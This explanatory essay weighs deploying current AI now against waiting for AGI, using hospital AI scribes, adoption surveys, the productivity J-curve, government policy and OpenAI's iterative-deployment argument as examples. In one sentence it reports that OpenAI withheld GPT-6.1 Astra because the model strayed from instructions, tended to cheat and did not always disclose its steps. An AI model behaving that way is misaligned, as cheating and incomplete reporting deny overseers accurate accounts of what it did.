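# Deploying current AI now or waiting for AGI: whether benefits and learning carry forward

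## What it means to deploy now or to wait for AGI

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, unlike systems built for a single job. The best known are large language models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers release better ones every few months, and several say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Everyone who might use today's models therefore has to decide whether to use them now, despite their faults, or wait for something much better.

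Those who favour deploying current AI now argue that the benefits begin at once and that using it teaches people lessons that stay valuable as models improve. Some critics think these lessons go out of date with each new model, or that the money would do more good later. Others think that immature systems cause irreversible damage.

### A hospital and its records

A hospital might have to decide whether to rebuild its record-keeping around today's models or wait two years. The current product is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for each hour of direct care, according to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate such tools. The need is clear, but how well scribes meet it is less certain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*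 followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, describes a randomised trial with 238 physicians in which two scribes both reduced task load. The review's pooled estimate of time saved is too imprecise to rule out no saving.

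The hospital can start with a pilot, a limited trial it can learn from before it commits. UCHealth in Colorado tried Abridge's AI scribe with 250 providers for nine months, then extended it to nearly a third of its roughly 6,000 clinicians, according to *UCHealth selects systemwide AI scribe* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Waiting also has value. Economists use the term "option value" for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open while more information comes in. Epic, a very large supplier of electronic health records, announced its own built-in scribe in August 2025 and had it running at seven or more organisations by February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). A hospital on Epic's system that had waited those six months could choose between a separate product and one inside the software it already used. Technology leaders at some hospitals that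 had moved earlier told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, that contracts with other vendors kept them from switching. This is a mild case of lock-in, where switching away from an early choice isn't worth it. But early adoption doesn't always lead to lock-in. Mount Nittany Health in Pennsylvania was already paying a couple of hundred dollars per provider each month for Microsoft's scribe and still planned to move to Epic's.

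Installing the scribe is also the quick part of the job. Most technologies need complementary investment in data, skills, processes and organisation before they bring benefits, and this can take much longer than two years. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) chose a supplier for its new records system in 2018 and paused the rollout in 2023. The system has now reached 17 of 170 medical centres, and the VA plans to finish by 2031, as TechTarget reported in *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. Meanwhile, the VA has added Abridge's scribe to both the old and new systems. So a hospital could reasonably start on its records now and choose a model later, or buy a scribe now without rebuilding anything around it.

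How much of the hospital's work would still be useful after two years depends partly on upgrade capture, the share of later model improvement that an installed system can absorb without a rebuild. The share is high if the vendor can swap in a better model behind the same screen, and low if the hospital has designed its forms and checks around one model's typical mistakes. It also depends on transfer, the share of what people learnt with one model that stays useful with the next. Knowing how to ask patients for consent to a recording probably carries over, but a trick for getting one model to spell drug names correctly may not. Using the system can also cause deskilling, the loss of human skill, or the failure to form it, because a machine does the work. For example, a junior doctor who has never written a full note may struggle to spot a bad one.

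### When the wait would end

A hospital that waits for AGI, rather than for a fixed two years, has to know what would count as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, points out that this definition requires both breadth across kinds of work and the ability to do that work without a person directing every step.

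OpenAI has not kept to that one test. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) cites a press report that the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies ended the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, but also called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI agents in unfamiliar game-like environments, said Astra's high score did not prove AGI, because those environments, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

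The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, sets a much harder condition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that was better than most people at most jobs but only mediocre at tax law could pass OpenAI's test but would fail this one. The institute's median expert expects AI to meet this condition only decades from now. The standard of "nearly all cognitive work, at least as well as people" falls somewhere between the two.

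On Brockman's view, the hospital's wait ended in September 2026, but on the institute's definition it could last for decades. A more useful comparison for anyone setting a budget is between the best model on sale now and the one likely to be on sale at a specific later date. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, advised organisations in 2024 to plan for four futures: a plateau, linear improvement, exponential improvement and AGI. He added that even if model development stopped completely, years of disruption would follow, because organisations had not yet integrated the systems they had.

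### Who is waiting

A developer, an organisation and a government can each wait for AGI, but a good reason for one of them to wait often doesn't apply to the others.

A developer can choose not to release a model, meaning not to make it available to people outside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, the model strayed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat and did not always disclose the steps it took. A day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced and a fifth of the price, so withholding one model need not mean stopping all releases. Developers also differ on whether to release models on the way to very advanced AI. Under iterative deployment, a company releases successive models so that it can learn from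 each one how to make the next one safe. A straight shot means building very advanced AI without releasing intermediate products.

An organisation can delay adoption, which is its decision to put a model to regular use. The University of Texas at Austin told Becker's Hospital Review that it would not adopt Epic's AI scribe while it was about to switch on a new records system. In 2025 Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, asked health-system technology leaders whether they would wait 18 months for their records supplier to build an AI feature or install another company's proven product in three months. More than half said they would wait. Qventus reports that this preference is changing fast, but it has a commercial interest in that finding.

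A government can slow diffusion, the spread of use through an economy or society, for example by licensing certain uses or requiring proof of safety before a system goes into service. Some government decisions about AI concern only the government's own adoption. The VA, for instance, chose an AI scribe for its own clinics, and that choice did not bind other hospitals.

These decisions are easy to confuse, and a good reason for one may not apply to another. OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra don't apply to a scribe that runs on an older and better-tested model. A hospital may be right to wait because other hospitals will find the faults first, but if a government held back every hospital for that reason, nobody would be left to find them. (Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, told TechTarget that the company had improved its scribe by spending a lot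 of time on site with clinicians.) A government may also have grounds to slow a technology that benefits each buyer, if much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the purchase. A developer can learn a good deal from a release even when many of the organisations that try the model lose money on it.

### Use at the end of 2026

Many people already use current AI rather than wait for AGI. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying customers. In June OpenAI had reported one billion monthly users, a looser measure. US firms have moved more slowly. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks them whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to figures compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied, the share that said yes rose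 from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the start of October 2026. It was 25.0 per cent in the second half of October. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI "in producing goods or services" and has since asked about any business function. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the old question left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with 250 or more employees, the share that said yes went from about 12 per cent under the old question to about 30 per cent by February 2026 under the new one, and nobody can tell how much of that increase was real. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence",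 so the latest figures also need some care.

Models changed faster than firms did over the same months. According to OpenAI figures reported in Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 per cent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes per task. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions.

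How far behind firms appear to be depends on what a survey counts as using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI, well over twice the Census share. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Both surveys can count a firm as a user even if it has barely changed how it works. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what existing models can do and what people get from them the capability overhang. As a sign of this gap, the company reports that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user. This measures consumption of something OpenAI sells, and it does not show whether heavy users get seven times the value.

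### Five premises

The general case for deploying now rests on five claims. Its opponents do not all reject the same ones.

1. *Present benefits exceed present harms.* For the hospital, relief from paperwork has to outweigh the errors in the notes and the cost of checking them. People who oppose the rapid spread of immature systems deny this for many uses, often because the harm falls on someone other than the user. People who would rather wait for better models can grant it. A scribe may be worth buying today and worth more to a hospital that buys it in two years.

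2. *Use teaches what nobody can learn otherwise.* Supporters of iterative deployment lean on this claim most. Those who favour a straight shot deny it, since they expect a developer to learn enough from tests inside the company, and an organisation that waits is betting that it can learn from other people's mistakes. There is some evidence that practice helps. Anthropic (2026), in a report on the use of its model Claude, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after it controlled for task, model, country and type of use. But early users may be more skilled to begin with, people whom Claude disappointed had left the sample, and Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

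3. *That learning transfers to later models.* Advocates of waiting deny this most directly: if a new model makes the old workarounds pointless, the early adopter has paid for lessons that expire. Anthropic's result tells slightly against them. Its experienced users had signed up before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and they still did better in February 2026, three months after that release. If the advantage came from practice, some of the practice carried over.

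4. *A late starter cannot catch up cheaply.* Advocates of early adoption point to slow groundwork of the VA's kind. Advocates of waiting reply that the late buyer gets a better product and skips the failed attempts. Both can be right about the same hospital, which could perhaps start a scribe subscription within months but might need a decade to replace its records system.

5. *Early use does not make the arrival of AGI more dangerous.* Supporters of iterative deployment go further and hold that early use makes it safer, because faults come to light while the stakes are still low. Opponents of rapid spread deny the premise. They argue that sales of today's products pay for a race towards AGI, and that institutions come to depend on systems they can no longer withdraw. A single hospital can leave this out of its sums, since its choice of scribe will not affect how AGI arrives. A leading developer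 or a large government cannot.

Few people need all five. Present benefits alone can justify the hospital's deployment if it signs a short contract and the scribe pays for itself before the contract ends. Once the hospital rebuilds its records around the software, the case also depends on whether its gains transfer to later systems and how hard it would be to catch up if it waited. A developer that releases models for the sake of safety could accept a net loss now if the lessons were valuable enough, but its case fails if those lessons do not apply to the next model.

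## The case for adopting now: benefits forgone and groundwork that takes time

An organisation that delays adopting AI permanently loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime. If an AI scribe saves a doctor half an hour a day, a hospital that waits two years to buy one can't recover the time its doctors would have saved, however good the later product is. Advocates of adopting now also argue that most of the benefit of a new technology comes after years of preparation, so an organisation that starts preparing only when AGI arrives will have the technology long before it can do much with it. This second argument matters more for large organisations.

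### How much people leave unused

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) makes the first argument on behalf of whole countries. It argues that people, companies and governments use only a small part of what existing models can do, and that this gap "will not disappear on its own". Its main evidence is the sevenfold difference between power users and typical users of ChatGPT.

To get that figure, the company counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. It looked only at subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who all had the same models and tools, and divided the monthly use of the subscriber at the 95th percentile by that of the median subscriber. The difference per message was almost threefold, which suggests that heavy users ask both more questions and harder ones. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as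 many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber. Even among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19 per cent had never tried its data analysis and 14 per cent had never used its reasoning.

But a shopkeeper with easy questions would use few reasoning tokens even if ChatGPT already helped with everything it could. OpenAI calls the sevenfold ratio an imperfect proxy. It cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies to connect heavy use with value. People who used the advanced features reported saving more time, but these are their own estimates, and someone whose job suits AI would probably use more features and save more time anyway.

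OpenAI gives the example of Fleurique Franke, a general practitioner in the Netherlands with two clinics and about 4,300 patients, who built customised versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She reviews every reply and estimates that the system saves her a third of her time. Other doctors could buy the same subscription, but they would still have to fit it to their practices, as she did.

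George Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applies the argument to nations. Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries. He warns that countries which use AI less may fall behind in ways that are "difficult to reverse", and points out that leading countries use three times as much reasoning per person as lagging ones. But Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. OpenAI's own methodology note suggests this is because, where $20 is a large share of a monthly income, the few who pay it are likely to be unusually keen users. So the ranking is a poor guide to which economies are gaining most. The comparison also covers a single period, so it can't show whether a country that falls behind struggles to catch up.

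### Who has to change

People who agree that the gap exists disagree about its cause. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports the view of Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, that employees give AI the wrong tasks. Some are too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, and some are far too big. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of product, put more of the burden on the company. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, she writes that models can do far more than most people experience day to day, and she proposes a more proactive assistant that remembers context and connects to other services.

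If Simo is right, a hospital could wait for OpenAI to fix the product before buying it. But waiting won't help much if Chatterji is right, because staff who give today's model the wrong tasks would give them to a better model too.

In One Useful Thing in 2024, Ethan Mollick complained that the big AI developers had published almost no documentation for non-specialists, which left people to learn from rumour and trial and error. He also thought it took around ten hours of use to understand what a model could do, and found that very few people in even his large audiences had spent that long. Most people could fit ten hours into a fortnight, so individuals have a good reason to start but little reason to fear starting late. The argument for an early start is stronger for organisations, because they have to change the way many people work together.

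Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the organisational argument in most detail. In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, published at the end of 2025, he wrote of a "model overhang" and said companies would have to build systems around models, with memory, access permissions and tools, before they saw much real-world effect. Six months later, in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, Nadella (2026) said a company should turn its workflows and accumulated judgment into AI systems that improve with use, train models on records of its own work, and make its institutional memory searchable. He said it should also write private tests that show whether a new model does the company's work better. If all this works, the company can replace the general-purpose model without losing what he calls the "company veteran" expertise. He argues that companies that do this early will have an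 advantage that is hard to copy, whichever model comes next.

His advice addresses the worry that early investment is wasted when a better model appears, but only to the extent that the expertise carries over to the new model. It also shows that the limiting factor is organisational work, which no developer can supply with the next release.

### What factories had to rebuild

The economic historian Paul David described the classic case of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

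A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts throughout the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the shafts short and placed machines according to the power they needed, regardless of the order of the work. To run even one machine, the engine had to turn every shaft.

Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement at first. They saved some energy by replacing the steam engine with a motor, or by giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order materials moved, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the others. This required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to plan them. Productivity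 growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to growth in electric motor capacity.

A hospital that adds an AI scribe to its existing forms is at roughly the same stage as a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. The hospital saves some time, but it still collects the same information in the same order for the same people.

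David's history gives less support to the idea that everyone should hurry. Factories were slow to electrify partly because their steam-powered plants still worked, and replacing them often didn't pay. Electrifying was easier for expanding industries, which were building new plants anyway. A manufacturer who built for the first time in 1920 could go straight to individual motors and skip the halfway arrangements that earlier adopters had paid for. Electrification shows that groundwork can take decades across an economy, but whether a particular owner should have started in 1890 depended on the age of his factory.

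### The productivity J-curve

A technology also looks worse than it is while people are still doing the groundwork. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this happens with general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions around them.

Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever growth in output is left over once they have accounted for growth in inputs:

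g_A = g_Y − s_K × g_K − s_N × g_N

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_K that of capital, and g_N that of labour and other variable inputs. The weights s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid for each. The remainder, g_A, is growth in total factor productivity, which is how much more a firm or an economy produces from the same inputs.

The formula mismeasures productivity when firms invest in things that accountants don't record, such as new processes, trained staff and cleaned-up data. While a firm is building these assets, it uses labour and capital, but the assets don't count as output, so productivity seems to fall. Later, the assets help produce goods that do count as output, but the assets themselves don't count as inputs, so productivity seems to jump. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

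Suppose a company has 100 workers, and each makes one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop production work to redesign the company's processes around AI. The redesign brings no benefit until it is finished, and then it adds five units a year indefinitely.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers on redesign | Recorded output | Recorded change in productivity | Output including the new asset, at cost |
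|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | +16.7% | 105 |

In year 1 the accounts show a 10 per cent fall, though the workers have produced as much as before: 90 units of goods and an asset that cost 10. In year 3 the accounts show a jump of nearly 17 per cent with no extra input. The five additional units are the return on the asset, which the company spent two years building and never entered in its books. Full accounts would count the asset's services as an input and show no change in productivity in either year.

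On the same figures, the company gives up 20 units and needs four years of gains to earn them back, so it breaks even at the end of year 6. A rival that waits two years before doing the same produces 100, 100, 90 and 90 units in years 1 to 4, a total of 380. The early starter produces 90, 90, 105 and 105, a total of 390. Their annual output is equal after that, so waiting loses the rival ten units, or two years of the benefit. But if a new model in year 3 made half of the early starter's redesign useless, its gain would fall to 2.5 units a year and it would need eight years of gains to break even. A rival that waited for that model and kept its whole redesign would overtake it.

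A manager in year 2 can't tell from the accounts whether the ten workers have spent two years on a redesign that will never work. Anyone who loses money on AI can therefore say that the investment hasn't paid off yet, and for a while nobody can use the accounts to prove them wrong. A company needs some other sign of progress, such as fewer corrections per document or a process that takes three steps instead of seven.

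Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate the hidden assets across the economy. When investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the economists attribute part of the difference to unrecorded investment. In the working-paper version of their study, they found that US productivity, adjusted for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. They described the effects of AI-related investment as small but growing.

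The gap was still widening in 2017, so official statistics were understating productivity growth decades after firms began to buy computers. Perhaps firms kept building new assets as fast as they used the old ones. Whatever the reason, an adopter can't count on a quick upturn. The method also relies on investors having valued firms sensibly. If share prices rose on exaggerated hopes for AI, some of the excess would look like useful groundwork. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that productivity growth may also be weak because the promise of the new technology is unfounded. National totals can't show which explanation is right for a given company, though economists have since looked for the same dip in data on individual firms.

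### Knowing enough to learn more

The J-curve explains why early adopters have to be patient, but it doesn't show that late adopters, who could go through the same dip later, would end up behind. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, gives a reason they might. The term means a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, which depends largely on what the firm already knows. A programmer who knows one language learns a second faster, and a hospital that has measured the errors of one AI scribe knows what to ask the seller of another.

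Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm which stopped investing in a fast-moving field could be shut out of it, for two reasons. Each year's learning makes the next year's easier, so a firm that has missed several years must spend more to learn the same thing. It also gets worse at spotting opportunities. Because it doesn't understand the field, it underestimates what it is missing and sees no reason to start investing again. Hiring outside experts doesn't always solve the problem, because they bring general knowledge but don't know how the firm's departments work or who in it needs to be told what.

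Their evidence came from American manufacturers' spending on research and development, which responded to how difficult it was to learn in each industry, as the theory predicts. They reasoned that firms could be locked out permanently because learning builds on itself, but they didn't follow shut-out firms over time. Using a chatbot is also much easier than keeping up with semiconductor physics, and developers have good reason to make it easier still.

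If the theory of absorptive capacity does apply to AI, it gives an organisation a reason to keep learning, which can cost much less than full adoption. A hospital might preserve most of its ability to judge new scribes by having a few clinicians test each one on the same hundred recorded visits. This testing would not shorten the ten years the hospital might need to replace its records system. David's factories show why some large projects need to start well before the result is useful.

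### Governments that fall behind

A government has to oversee AI as well as use it. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, thinks that a government that neglects using AI will be worse at overseeing it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) gives three reasons for the US federal government to adopt AI faster.

Her first point is that if AI speeds up events in the economy and in security, officials will have more to understand and less time to respond. Companies may start using AI to take important actions faster than regulators can follow with today's methods. An agency can't build the capacity it needs during an emergency, because it must first hire and vet people, train staff and update sensitive systems.

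The second is about power. A government without experienced staff can't properly compare suppliers or check their claims, so it becomes dependent on the companies it is meant to oversee. Power could also shift within government towards the agencies that can handle more work with AI. She notes that the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts.

Third, Vaintrob expects that a government that adopts AI slowly now will probably adopt it too fast later. A public failure or a change in political priorities would push agencies to automate quickly, with less time for testing and security. By then the systems would be more capable and more dangerous to deploy badly, and perhaps only a few companies would sell them. Gradual adoption gives agencies time to find mistakes in less important work first.

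She also expects the gap to widen. Successful users gain money and expertise that make the next step easier, and when growth in capability accelerates, a government that stays the same number of years behind falls further behind in capability. If capability doubled every year, a government two years behind would always have a quarter of what leading companies had, but the absolute difference would double annually. Whether that is a crisis depends on the job. A government might never match the other side in cyber defence, but the two-year-old models available to it would keep getting better at processing benefit claims.

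Part of Vaintrob's evidence that government lagged was that private employers were four times as likely as public ones to post jobs related to AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the pace and scope of federal adoption had since increased, although use remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. This weakens a prediction of general stagnation, but the agencies that would have to oversee AI may still be short of capacity.

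Her argument is strongest as a case for expertise. A regulator probably can't judge AI systems well if nobody on its staff has used them seriously, but it may not need to run its own operations on them, just as an aviation regulator doesn't need its own airline. She wants government to recruit technical staff, simplify procurement, repair its data systems and fund testing, and much of that would be useful even if agencies bought few models for some time.

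Vaintrob also lists serious risks. People who control a government's AI could use it to subvert democratic decisions, unreliable systems could fail in critical services, and heavy official use could encourage rival states to race. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* thought she had said too little about the downsides, including the danger that policymakers would come to depend on AI. Her organisation, Forethought, has since discussed a related risk at more length. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that when AI replaces people in the military, surveillance and law enforcement, nobody may be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. A single target for government adoption therefore makes little sense, because it would count a laboratory that tests models for dangerous faults and a police force that automates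 arrests as the same kind of progress.

### What governments have adopted as policy

Many governments now treat slow AI adoption as a problem to solve. China has set the most explicit targets. In August 2025 its State Council published guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The initiative also aims to make China an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The guidelines leave unclear what counts as penetration. Since smart devices count towards the targets, China might make progress as people replace their phones, without much change in how its factories or hospitals work.

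The United States has no comparable number. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies slow adoption as a bottleneck and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try systems under relaxed rules, along with shared standards, less regulation and support for exports. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget had told large agencies to write strategies for removing barriers to their own use of AI.

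The European Union's main numerical goal for adoption, set before ChatGPT existed, is for 75 per cent of EU companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company can therefore count towards the goal, which is part of the Digital Decade programme, without using AI. In October 2025 the European Commission added an Apply AI Strategy. It encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, directs about €1 billion towards adoption in selected sectors, and turns the EU's network of digital innovation hubs into centres where smaller firms can get help.

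None of this explains why a state should push firms to adopt AI when they could choose to do so themselves. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that markets left alone will adopt too little. One reason is spillovers. A firm that works out how to use AI in a foundry pays for all its failed attempts, while competitors can copy the method that works. Each firm may therefore sensibly wait for another to go first. CSIS proposes that universities train students to help local businesses adopt AI, and that the government reward those universities with more generous research overheads.

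The spillover argument justifies paying for experiments whose results others can use, but not paying every firm to adopt, because the thousandth foundry to copy a known method teaches the others very little. CSIS also invokes competition with China and compares AI with the early car industry, in which European engineers led at first but Americans built the assembly lines, the roads and the mass market. This is a fair warning that inventing a technology doesn't guarantee its benefits. But the United States overtook Europe after starting behind, so the same history also suggests that latecomers can catch up.

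### The sellers' interest

Much of the case for adopting now comes from people who sell AI. For example, OpenAI's list of remedies for countries includes partnerships with OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treated posts by Nadella and Simo as a shared message that users, not models, were the bottleneck. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) interpreted a line from a later essay by Nadella as a warning, a pitch and an outline of the future Microsoft would prefer.

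The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that talk of a "capability gap" seems to him a way to avoid saying that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want enough to keep using. When he wrote, ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 5 per cent paid. OpenAI's figures showed that 80 per cent of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. Evans suggests that a chatbot may be the wrong product for people who can't think of anything to do with it in an average week.

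Use has grown since then, to more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Growth on this scale suggests that people want the product, but only about 8 per cent of users pay, and the totals don't show how deeply people use it. PPC Land's *Nadella blogs about AI slop*, citing The Information, reports that days before he published his post about the overhang, Nadella told managers that Microsoft's flagship AI product "doesn't really work". He was complaining about Copilot's connections to Gmail and Outlook, so employees who ignored those features had judged them correctly.

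Evans's explanation isn't a case for waiting for AGI, though. He doubts that a better model would help someone who has found no use for the current one. He thinks most people lack a product designed for a particular job, and that somebody has to invent those products by trying things out. OpenAI similarly says that discovering new uses for its tools takes a community of people exploring them. An organisation can find out fairly cheaply which explanation fits its own staff. It can train one team on the tool it already has, give another team a product built for its work using the same underlying model, and compare how much each gets done.

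The economic argument for groundwork is independent of AI vendors' claims. David wrote about factories, and Cohen and Levinthal about industrial research, decades before companies sold chatbots. (At least one author of the J-curve paper disclosed a financial relationship that may be relevant.) But this research gives little reason to buy more of what OpenAI measures. A hospital that took it seriously might spend its first year making its records consistent, identifying which notes nobody reads and recording how often its clinicians correct a draft. Most of the money would go on its own staff's time, and it could wait until the end to choose a model.

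## The case for releasing models step by step on the way to AGI

Advocates of early adoption want hospitals and governments to start preparing before AGI arrives. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. The argument gives a company that considers AGI dangerous a reason to keep releasing the models that lead up to it.

### Learning while the stakes are low

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing models step by step because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. If people can't foresee what will go wrong, they have to find out by using the technology, and it is better to do that while the models are too weak to do much damage. The company releases a model, watches what happens, fixes what it can and applies the lessons to the next one. By the time it builds AGI, it should already have made most of its mistakes. Without those earlier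 releases, the world would have only "one shot to get it right", as OpenAI put it, when AGI arrived.

OpenAI also expected a gradual transition to give people time to learn AI's benefits and drawbacks from experience, governments time to write rules, and the economy time to adjust. It thought more use of AI would generally do good in itself.

These arguments support different amounts of release. A developer might find many of a model's faults by letting a few hundred people use it under supervision. But a parliament can't learn from a model that only the developer's staff have seen, and the public benefits little from it.

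OpenAI promised to be more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. It said it would significantly change its plans for step-by-step release if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't say how anyone would tell when that had happened. It has since adopted a Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding which precautions they need.

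### How much depends on continuity

A developer can learn about the next model from the current one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to imagine AGI as a sudden event, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

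On the older view, AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, so all people can do is practise for it, by treating today's models with far more caution than they seem to need. On the newer view, progress is gradual and people make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment makes AI safer. OpenAI says people who held the older view saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who held the newer view saw it as a chance to learn.

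How much a developer can learn about the next model by releasing the current one depends on how many faults they share. Suppose the next model will have 100 kinds of serious fault, and public use of the current model reveals half of those the two models share. If they share 80, the developer can fix 40 before the next launch. If a new training method means they share only 20, the developer can fix 10. Users of the current model suffer the same harm in both cases. The worst faults may also be among those the models don't share, because the current model may be too weak to exhibit them.

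In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes a similar objection from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubts that the changes between OpenAI's systems will always be so small. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he expects some future models to differ so much from their predecessors that the old precautions stop working, perhaps just as failures become more dangerous.

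OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models, or from models trained in other ways, as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The qualification is sensible, but it leaves open how much the company should rely on those lessons when deciding whether the next release is safe.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first refused to release it in full because it feared malicious use. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI now presents that decision as an example of outsized caution, based on its older view that AGI would arrive suddenly.

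Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2's release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, says this rewrites history. Nolan reports that Brundage insists no part of the decision was based on the assumption that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage regards GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it had learnt at each one.

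The record from 2019 mostly supports him. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI published a reduced version of GPT-2 in February and announced a "staged release" in May, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to study the risks. By August it had released a version half the size of the full model. After six months, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, that two other teams had adopted staged releases, and that research partners at Cornell had found that synthetic text could convince people. OpenAI released the full model in November. Larger models were already available by then, but the company had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

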